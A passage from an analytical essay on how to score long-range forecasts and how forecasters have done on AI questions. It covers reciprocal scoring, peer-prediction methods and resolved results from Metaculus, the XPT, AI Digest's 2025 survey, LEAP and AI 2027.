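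This method doesn't reward the long-range forecast, however. A contestant's prize depends on short-range questions, such as next year's benchmarks, and is the same however little effort they put into forecasting extinction by 2100. The method also assumes that people who are good at short-range questions are good at long-range ones. Most of the evidence about superforecasters comes from questions that resolved within about two years. Astral Codex Ten calls a study of 25-year forecasts the "lone bright spot" in research on longer ranges. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare the XPT participants' accuracy on questions ending in 2024, 2030 and 2050, but the full comparison is decades away.

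Short-range questions can also cover indicators, which are events that would change a long-range forecast if they happened. The size of the change depends on how much more likely the indicator is in one possible future than in the other. A forecaster might give an AI catastrophe a 10% chance. If an indicator has a 60% chance of appearing in a world heading for catastrophe and a 50% chance otherwise, seeing it raises the forecast to only about 12%. If it had a 10% chance otherwise, seeing it would raise the forecast to 40%. Few questions about the next two years are likely to be that informative about the year 2100, and forecasters also have to agree on the indicator's probabilities, which nobody can check.

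In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Tetlock and his co-authors propose testing people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments, including which questions those forecasters consider informative. This method scores people against other people's opinions instead of against events.

### Predicting another group of forecasters

Reciprocal scoring applies the same idea to the forecasts themselves. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Forecasters can therefore be paid without waiting for the outcome, even when the event is decades away or would kill them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might produce honest forecasts because, if every team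 expects the others to aim for accuracy, the best way to match them is to give the most accurate answer.

Forecasters rewarded only for matching each other could settle on any of several answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once the others have settled on one of these answers, nobody gains by giving a different one. The researchers avoid this problem by assuming that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer.

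The method also gives people a reason to leave information that only they have out of their forecasts. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make private information rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding some obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument works for published articles, but if the information is an unreleased result from an AI company and each person has a 1% chance of learning of it, the other team will miss it about 60% of the time.

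To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, at the end of that month. Each person gave five percentiles for each quantity. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group could win prizes for a good Brier score, another for closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery, regardless of accuracy. The panel's 17 superforecasters competed for prizes based on the real outcomes. The table gives each group's median error, in units based on the lottery group's spread.

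| Reward | Error of the 50% forecast | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters, Brier score | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring, and both did clearly better than the lottery. On full distributions, reciprocal scoring improved on the lottery by about two-thirds as much as ordinary scoring did.

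The measure used for distributions is poor, though. It adds up the squared distances between each percentile and the outcome, which favours narrow distributions even when the uncertainty is real. In an example from the paper, a forecaster gives percentiles of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 75, for a total error of 1,125. Someone who entered 80 degrees five times would have had an error of 125. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether reciprocal scoring produces good distributions, which forecasts of AI timelines need.

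In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, with and without 13 policies. Most of these forecasts could not be checked against outcomes, because the government would not try each policy separately on the same population. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave less support to the high rank of a stay-at-home order.

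The forecasts that assumed no new policy can be checked against what happened. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000, near the forecasters' 75th percentile. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. One pandemic isn't enough to show that the forecasters were badly calibrated. But the teams had been reading the same published models and news, and the error didn't show up as disagreement between them.

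Of the 19 forecasters who answered an anonymous survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They put the average difference at about 15%.

### How the XPT used predictions of others

Participants in the XPT gave their own forecast of each risk and separately predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say. The Forecasting Research Institute offered bonuses to people who predicted others' answers well and wrote persuasive explanations. It described this as a test of whether such skill is an early sign of reliability.

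Participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave much lower risks of extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the probability of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the bottom fifth. For experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors may understand their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to trust their lower numbers.

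Part of the pattern could arise without any difference in understanding, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. This assumption causes little error when their own view is near the middle, but someone who gives extinction a 32% chance and expects others to be similar will predict them badly, whether or not 32% is right. This can't easily explain the whole pattern, because the experts who predicted others best gave estimates well below their own group's median of 6%. But they also had to predict the superforecasters, whose median was 1%, so a low estimate may still have helped them.

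### Truth serums and markets that settle themselves

Other forms of peer prediction also pay people according to what their peers report, but try to avoid rewarding plain conformity. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(actual share / predicted share),

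where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose researchers say whether AGI is more likely than not by 2040 and predict how others will answer. If 40% say yes, but the average predictions were 25% for "yes" and 75% for "no", each "yes" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 and each "no" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. "Yes" scores higher, even though it is the minority answer, because it was more common than the researchers predicted.

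This rewards honesty if people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who expects AGI by 2040 would then predict more "yes" answers than sceptics do, assuming that others have seen the same evidence. The sceptics' lower predictions pull down the average prediction, so the believer expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. But a believer who thinks everyone overestimates the number of "yes" answers would do better to answer "no".

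Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and others that found the truth serum made answers in online surveys more honest. They also describe choice-matching, a related method that ties part of a respondent's reward to how well people who picked the same answer predict the whole group's answers. Both methods are meant to elicit what people sincerely think. If thousands of researchers sincerely believed something false about AI, even a perfect truth serum would elicit that false belief.

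A market can also use a later forecast in place of the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe one in which traders report in turn and the market has some chance of closing after each report. If the last trader says q, an earlier trader who said r earns, up to a constant,

q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r).

This is the log score with q in place of the actual outcome, and it is highest when r = q. The last trader has seen every earlier report and also has their own information. An earlier trader's best guess of that better-informed forecast should be their own current belief, just as today's forecast of Saturday's weather is the best guess of what a well-made forecast for Saturday will be tomorrow.

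If such a market had a 10% chance of closing after each report, it would last ten reports on average, so a question about 2100 could pay out within days. But the market pays all but the last few traders according to the final report, so that report has to be a good forecast. The last few traders need some other reason to be careful, since nobody reports after them. Seeing every earlier report also doesn't help much if all the traders relied on the same mistaken article.

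### Letting a panel vote later

LEAP will resolve its question about AGI by a later vote of its own panel. Unlike with reciprocal scoring, the panel will have seen more of what happened by the time it votes, so it can correct a view that nearly everyone shares in 2026 but that can look absurd by 2035.

However, the forecasters and the judges may be the same people. A panelist who could win an accuracy prize for forecasting AGI by 2035 has a reason to vote that it exists by then. The prize gives them little incentive to vote dishonestly, because one vote among several hundred rarely decides the result. A shared reluctance to admit error could matter more. If most panelists expected AGI to come late and it came early, they would have to vote against their own forecasts. An intermediary could reduce this problem by having separate people judge the question.

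LEAP's question about slow, moderate or rapid progress resolves in 2030, so its panelists will have to judge it fairly soon. A vote can't resolve a question about extinction, and nobody knows who would vote on events beyond the panelists' careers.

### Rewarding agreement with a mistake

The main objection to all these peer-based methods is that a group can agree and be wrong. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, but expects the other group's median to be 1%, earns the most by reporting 1%. An intermediary that uses this method therefore pays people to suppress the forecast it most needs to hear, one from a person who has noticed what everyone else missed.

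Karger and colleagues' own model shows how strong this pressure can be. They assume that forecasters care about the truth, with strength α, and about a prize for closeness to the group, with strength π. A forecaster then reports a weighted average,

(α × own best estimate + π × expected group forecast) / (α + π).

If the prize matters three times as much as the truth, the person who believes the probability is 10% reports 3.25%. A bigger prize would bring the report even closer to 1%.

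In the paper, this formula leads to honest forecasts because the model assumes that each person's information is an unbiased signal of the truth. Nobody then expects the group to be wrong in a particular direction, so the two terms are the same, and a bigger prize only makes everyone work harder. But that assumption rules out a shared error, so the proof is not evidence against one. Karger and colleagues argue separately that forecasters with strong records are unlikely to be biased, since superforecasters have been well calibrated on many subjects.

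That defence is weak for AI. Most XPT participants underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. In 2022, a participant who correctly forecast faster progress would have improved their Brier score but worsened their reciprocal score.

In the 2021 experiment, reciprocal and ordinary scoring produced equally accurate central forecasts, which counters the worry that people will guess carelessly at what others will say. The result is weaker evidence that reciprocal scoring avoids shared errors, because the panel that people had to match was competing for accuracy on events a few weeks away. Skilled forecasters are unlikely to be badly wrong together about oil prices at the end of the month, but a panel forecasting extinction will never have outcomes to correct its errors.

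For extinction forecasts, it may be fairer to compare reciprocal scoring with no reward for accuracy, since ordinary scoring isn't available. The lottery group did worse than the reciprocal group, so some accountability to skilled peers is probably better than none when the main danger is laziness, though it could be worse than none when the main danger is that the peers are wrong.

Using several reference groups would keep any single consensus from setting the target. Karger and colleagues mention a proposal by Scoblic and others to identify four schools of thought on China and reward forecasters for predicting what each would say. An intermediary could do the same with people who expect AGI soon and people who don't. Forecasters would still give their own probabilities separately, as they did in the XPT, without being penalized for dissent or rewarded for accuracy.

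## What happened when AI forecasts came due

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but forecasters have also answered a few hundred questions about AI with deadlines a few months or years away, and many of those deadlines have passed. Forecasters have underestimated most benchmark scores since 2021, but the common summary that they underestimate AI is wrong about several other things they tried to predict. A simple count of the misses also makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

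### Metaculus before ChatGPT

From December 2018 to December 2019, Metaculus ran an AI forecasting tournament with the AI Index, a project that compiles statistics on the field. Forecasters made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives an average Brier score of 0.146 on the resolved questions, much better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. Many questions were still open, though, and the ones that resolve quickly are probably easier than the rest.

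By July 2021, Metaculus had resolved 16 numeric questions about AI on which a high or low answer pointed clearly to faster or slower progress. Eight answers came out on the fast side of the forecast and eight on the slow side. But the forecasts were overconfident. About eight of the 16 answers should have fallen between the forecast's quartiles, and only two did. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly about once in 480 tries. Both answers that fell within the range were counts of papers published on some topic, which are easy to extrapolate. On other questions, forecasters failed to consider causes such as bitcoin miners driving up the price of graphics chips.

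Metaculus had also resolved 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. The forecasts implied that 17 or 18 of these developments would happen, and 11 did. If anything, forecasters at that time overestimated AI progress.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned another Metaculus tournament, this time with cash prizes, and 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Open Philanthropy (2023) published an analysis of the results, whose author warns that nobody else had thoroughly checked it. It used a log score, which is zero for a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed answers. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric questions on Metaculus. If the logarithms are natural, the AI forecasts typically gave the true answer about twice as much probability as an even spread would, compared with nearly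 nine times as much for all numeric questions. About 30% of the AI forecasts did worse than an even spread.

Some of the gap between 0.70 and 2.17 may come from how Metaculus set up the questions, since a very wide allowed range makes it easier to beat an even spread by a large factor. The author suggests the AI questions may have been harder, or forecasters may have worked on them less carefully despite the prizes. Questions with more forecasters didn't score better, and forecasts about two years ahead did no worse than those due within a year.

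Across the whole tournament, forecasts did not lean towards fast or slow progress, because two opposite errors offset each other. AI systems beat the forecasts on benchmarks, while computing power and the number of published papers grew more slowly than forecasters expected. The errors on computing power may be only weak evidence about AI, because some of those questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Forecasters were overconfident here too. When the true value was below a forecast's median, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. Only a fifth of a calibrated forecaster's overestimates would be that large.

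In 2023, Metaculus staff reviewed a wider set of AI questions in response to a claim that the site's AI forecasts were "near chance". On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The staff calculated that a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving the same probabilities would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, through bad luck. Always answering 50% is an easy rule to beat, though. Someone who knew that about 37% of such questions resolve "yes", and always forecast 37%, would score 0.23.

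For the 88 numeric questions, Metaculus averaged the Brier score over every possible threshold. An even spread of probability scored 0.172 and the community forecast scored 0.096. A second Metaculus forecast gave more weight to people with good records and then extremized the result, making it more confident. It improved on the community forecast for yes-or-no questions, with 0.182, but did slightly worse on numeric ones, with 0.103. A staff member explained that the community had been overconfident on its worst numeric questions and that extremizing made this worse.

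### The XPT's four AI questions

The XPT's participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Four of the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 were about how well AI would do on tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached the level of an Olympiad gold medal in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

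| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

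In 2022, the experts in each field expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did. This made the experts less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate, including hydrogen, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

Both groups did better than a sample of educated members of the public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But individual participants were less accurate than a rule that assumed the current trend would continue. The mix of questions suited that rule, so it might not beat forecasters on AI benchmarks alone.

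Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, had found a similar pattern in contests he began in 2021. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI's scores on benchmarks such as MATH were far into the upper tail of what forecasters had predicted. Superforecasters at Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests, missed by the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also reports that both experts and forecasters underestimated progress, but it claims that the experts missed by more. Both works cite Steinhardt's 2023 write-up, so either one of them misreports it or they mean different people by "experts".

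### A survey about 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI on December 31. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares 421 people's forecasts with the results. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, wrote it with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the XPT's forecasters.

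| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
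| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, though the FrontierMath result is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% at about the time the survey came out, so anyone who knew this had much less of the year's progress left to predict. Some respondents expected companies to hide high Cybench scores, because a model that excels at hacking attracts scrutiny. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified, partly because AI companies work hard to do well on that test.

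The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey used an outdated starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Their forecasts would have been too low even with the correct starting figure, since tripling it gives $19.2 billion.

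Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, although three questions are very weak evidence. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its ratings, so that forecast could not be scored.

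People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher scores on benchmarks such as FrontierMath than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The 2025 results therefore don't indicate which group's timeline is more likely to be right.

### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

LEAP, FRI's panel, is newer, and most of its questions are still open, but several of its forecasts for the end of 2026 have already turned out too low. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored forecasts by superforecasters, researchers and company leaders in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He also scored his own forecasts and is a LEAP panelist, so his assessment was not fully independent.

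| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% (median expert) | 33% around the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion in July 2026 |
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, who was above most panelists) | 94% in September 2026 |

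The programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. However, a reader commented that the test had only 15 hard problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points. The expert forecast amounts to two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. When FRI asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved only two problems that no earlier model had solved. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15 problems.

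The FrontierMath result is harder to explain away. Todd had also expected AI to reach 97% in 2030, and it came close more than three years early. Traders were surprised too. In May 2026, only four months before Todd's figure of 94%, they were paying 20 to 23 cents for a contract on AI scoring at least 90% before 2027 (Struct, *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?*). Events with a 20% chance do happen, so one contract can't show that the price was wrong.

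Todd thinks superforecasters and the public did worst, AI researchers did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what the leaders promised within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. His ranking of the groups suits his March 2025 argument that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also reports his own errors. The outcomes of three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. He adds that he and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

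According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey didn't expect AI to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the proof holds up, this miss would be much larger than the others. Mathematicians haven't validated the proof, and that could take several years, so it is too early to count the forecast as a miss.

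Even a confirmed proof would count against some forecasts more than others. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts a related question in August and September 2025, and Murphy and colleagues report a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. That forecast is compatible with success in 2026. Such a success would count more against Todd's own forecast of 7% by the end of 2027.

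### Forecasters who expected too much

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, is the best-known forecast of AI progress that turned out to be too fast. The project has graded the scenario's dated, numerical predictions twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The predicted score on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025 was 85%, and the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. Its annualized revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

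The grade of 65% depends on the averaging method. It is an average by category, which keeps the seven predictions about computing power from dominating the other eight. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. METR's time horizon is harder to grade because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown on that graph but 104% of the pace in the model behind it.

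In mid-2026 Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and put progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace. They had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one on SWE-Bench Verified, where results had been disappointing, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Because the two grades cover different predictions, the rise between them can't show that progress sped up. The scenario's largest error in the second grading was its prediction of how prominent AI would become in public opinion. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no change.

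Events have moved at 75% of the scenario's pace, which still makes it a good forecast by the standards of this subject, and Todd ranks it among the most accurate. The scenario described the path its authors thought most likely, not their median, and they thought delays were more likely than accelerations. Lifland's median date for an AI that could replace expert programmers was 2030, while the project's model gave December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks closer.

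The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the coming year and grades its past ones. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. The predictions had no probabilities attached, so we can't tell whether this 48% hit rate is good. It would be poor if the forecasters had been 90% sure of each prediction, but excellent if they had picked long shots.

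### Early events enter the tally first

Some of the apparent tendency to underestimate AI comes from scoring forecasts early. A perfectly calibrated forecaster might give each of 100 milestones a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by 2030. At the end of 2026, about ten will have happened, all of them years before their median dates. The other 90 will still be open, so a critic who counts only resolved questions will find that the forecaster's median date was too late in every case.

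Metaculus' AI questions from 2021 show how misleading this can be. Forty-one of them asked when something would happen. Seven had resolved by July of that year, six of them earlier than forecast, and five of those six before the forecast's 25% date. This looks like strong evidence that forecasters were too slow. But the picture changes if one takes all 41 questions and asks how likely each event was, according to the forecasters, to have happened by then:

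| Forecast chance that it would have happened | Questions | Events that had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

The first three rows should have produced at least 5.75 events, and they produced four. The last row can't show much, because some of those events probably had almost no chance of happening so soon. Taken together, the 41 questions suggest that forecasters were about right or slightly too fast. (Even this is uncertain, since one of the likeliest events may have met its criteria without anyone resolving the question.)

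Forecasts of benchmark scores have the same problem until their deadlines pass, because the best score on record can rise but not fall. A forecast of 14% for December is proved too low as soon as a model scores 33% in January, but a forecast of 90% can't be proved too high until December, even if the best score is stuck at 50%. So an October review of end-of-year forecasts, like most of Todd's, will find the underestimates first. The LEAP panelists who expected too much of AI in 2026 can't be identified yet.

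Scoring every question on a date chosen in advance, whatever has happened by then, avoids the bias from early resolution. AI Digest's survey did this, and it has the most balanced results of the recent checks. The XPT's questions about MATH, MMLU and QuALITY also asked about scores at set dates. But its Olympiad question asked for the year of the first gold medal, so it could have stayed open for decades if AI had kept failing. Without the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' average probability for the AI outcomes rises from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' from 24.6% to 30%. Both averages are still low, so early resolution can't fully explain the XPT forecasters' error.

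### Counting the same surprise many times

A single cause can also produce many misses. If a new training method makes AI better at everything, forecasters who didn't foresee it will underestimate results in mathematics, programming and security tests, so those errors aren't separate pieces of evidence about their judgement.

Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose there are n errors, equally large on average, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as informative as that of

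n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about two. More questions of the same kind hardly help, because however large n becomes, the result never goes above 1/ρ, which is again two. Nobody has measured the true correlation for AI questions, but it could well be that high for benchmarks over the same year.

The correlation also matters for comparisons between groups. Experts gave each of the XPT's four AI outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four came from one surprise about language models, the results favour the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The results are therefore a modest reason to prefer the experts on AI.

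Correlated errors can't explain the overconfidence on Metaculus in 2021. A single surprise about the speed of AI would have pushed the answers to the numeric questions in the same direction, but half were higher than forecast and half were lower.

### A late change of trend, or the wrong method

Some people think forecasters missed on many questions because of a single mistake. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd says his forecasts at the time were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and that he had corrected this by the end of the year. If others have done the same, the misses about 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts made now.

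Others blame the superforecasters' method. Superforecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, and adjust it for the case at hand. This works well for coups and elections, which have long histories. But a technology that improves by large factors every year has few useful precedents, and someone who starts from how rarely the world changes will keep underestimating its progress. Steinhardt's second contest supports this view, because the machine-learning researchers caught up that year but the superforecasters didn't. If the superforecasters had merely been unlucky in the first year, they should have caught up too.

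AI repeatedly beat the forecasts on benchmarks, in Open Philanthropy's tournament, Steinhardt's contests, the XPT and LEAP. If these were four independent tests and forecasters were equally likely to miss in either direction, AI would beat the forecasts in all four one time in 16. The tests overlap in time and subject, so the real chance is higher, and the pattern is suggestive but far from conclusive. AI Digest's survey and *AI 2027* don't fit the pattern, though both came from people who already expected rapid progress.

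Superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do on every question. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks two years earlier than the experts did, and expected AGI three years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked panelists twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and farming a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

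The problem seems to be which past trend forecasters extrapolate. The median expert forecast that METR's 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Todd's forecast of six hours implies a doubling about every four months, the rate Kokotajlo had adopted earlier that year. Both are base-rate forecasts in a sense, and they differ because the median expert's follows a slower trend.

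Todd also says he was wrong to assume that a benchmark score would rise by a similar number of points each year. But low scores tend to grow by a similar factor, so a rise from 2% to 4% reflects about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. If a score rose from 2% to 4% in one year, the same pace of progress would take it to about 8% the next year, not 6%.

If forecasters are slow to notice that a trend has changed, widening their ranges is safer than moving every AI date earlier. Answers on Metaculus often fell outside the ranges on both sides. Earlier dates would have helped in 2024 and 2025, but if progress slows, the same forecasters will probably be slow to notice that too, and adjusting for past underestimates would make their error worse.

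The record also gives no simple correction for forecasts of AI's effects, because the errors went in both directions. Revenue grew faster than almost everyone expected, while public concern, paper counts and the computing power of supercomputers grew more slowly than forecasters predicted. Few forecasters were surprised that AI had no large effect on employment. LEAP defines AGI by what AI can do at work and at what price, so errors in benchmark forecasts are only indirect evidence about when AGI will arrive.

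### When a change of forecast is itself a mistake

You can test a long-range forecast without waiting for the event by checking whether it drifts in a predictable direction, which a coherent forecast should not do. If you say 30% today but expect to say 40% next month, you already have some reason to think the chance is higher, and you should say 40% now.

Forecasts can still move a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and is waiting for the result of an experiment. The result has a one-in-four chance of raising the forecast to 60% and a three-in-four chance of lowering it to 20%. The forecast is certain to move, but the average of the possible new forecasts is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%, the same as today's, so nobody can expect to profit by betting on the direction.

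This rule applies to the probability that something happens by a fixed date, not to the median date, which platforms usually display. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived yet. The median wait is always about six and a half years, so the median date moves a year later with every year that passes without AGI, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. The chance that AGI arrives within ten years starts at 65.1%. After a year without AGI, the chance that it arrives by the same deadline is 61.3%. This drop is consistent with the original forecast, because a 10% chance of rising to 100% and a 90% chance of falling to 61.3% average to 65.1%.

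Metaculus' expected wait for AGI fell from 50 years to five, either because forecasters repeatedly updated too little or because they kept receiving surprising news. The fall looks like slow updating, since anyone who noticed the trend halfway through could have correctly predicted that it would continue. But AI did have several surprising years, which could have produced the same graph. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because there is only one history to examine and everyone noticed the trend after it had happened.

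The median date on the easier Metaculus question has since moved later, by 16 months between August 2025 and July 2026. If the chance of success were the same each month, the passing of time alone would move the date 11 months later. The other five months could come from forecasters changing their minds or from different people answering. The AI Futures Project also moved its dates later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026.

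Because of these reversals, a reader can't reliably improve a published AGI forecast by subtracting a few years, as they could if the dates always moved earlier. Someone who tried this on the easier Metaculus question in 2025 would have ended up further from where the forecast went next. But a forecast can move in both directions and still be wrong by decades, so the reversals don't show how accurate it is.

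A better test needs many questions. For any coherent forecaster, the expected sum of squared changes in a forecast equals the expected fall in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a probability p is p(1 − p). In the experiment example, the expected squared change is 0.25 × 0.3² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.03, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.21 to an average of 0.18. If someone reacts too slowly to news, their squared changes add up to less than the fall in uncertainty. A forecast that rises from 50% to 100% in ten equal steps has a total squared change of only 0.025, while its uncertainty falls by 0.25.

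Across 199 Metaculus questions about AI up to March 2023, the squared changes in the crowd's forecasts during the second half of each question's life averaged 0.022, while uncertainty fell by 0.014. For a coherent forecaster, the two figures would be equal on average, so by this measure the crowd moved about 50% too much. The difference is small enough to be chance, but if anything, these forecasters overreacted to news about AI.

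## What probabilities of AI catastrophe rest on

Forecasters who predict next year's benchmark scores soon find out how well they did. Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, so a figure such as a 3% chance that AI will cause it by 2100 deserves only as much trust as the reasoning behind it. Some people think this reasoning is too weak for governments to use.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for that view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to past frequencies, by deriving it from a model, or by asking for trust in their judgment. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI. They object to governments using such forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, such as a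 ban on releasing AI models openly, but not to the forecasts as research or as a guide for private companies. They argue that a democratic government owes people reasons for limiting their freedom, and that a forecaster's unexplained probability doesn't provide one.

### Past frequencies

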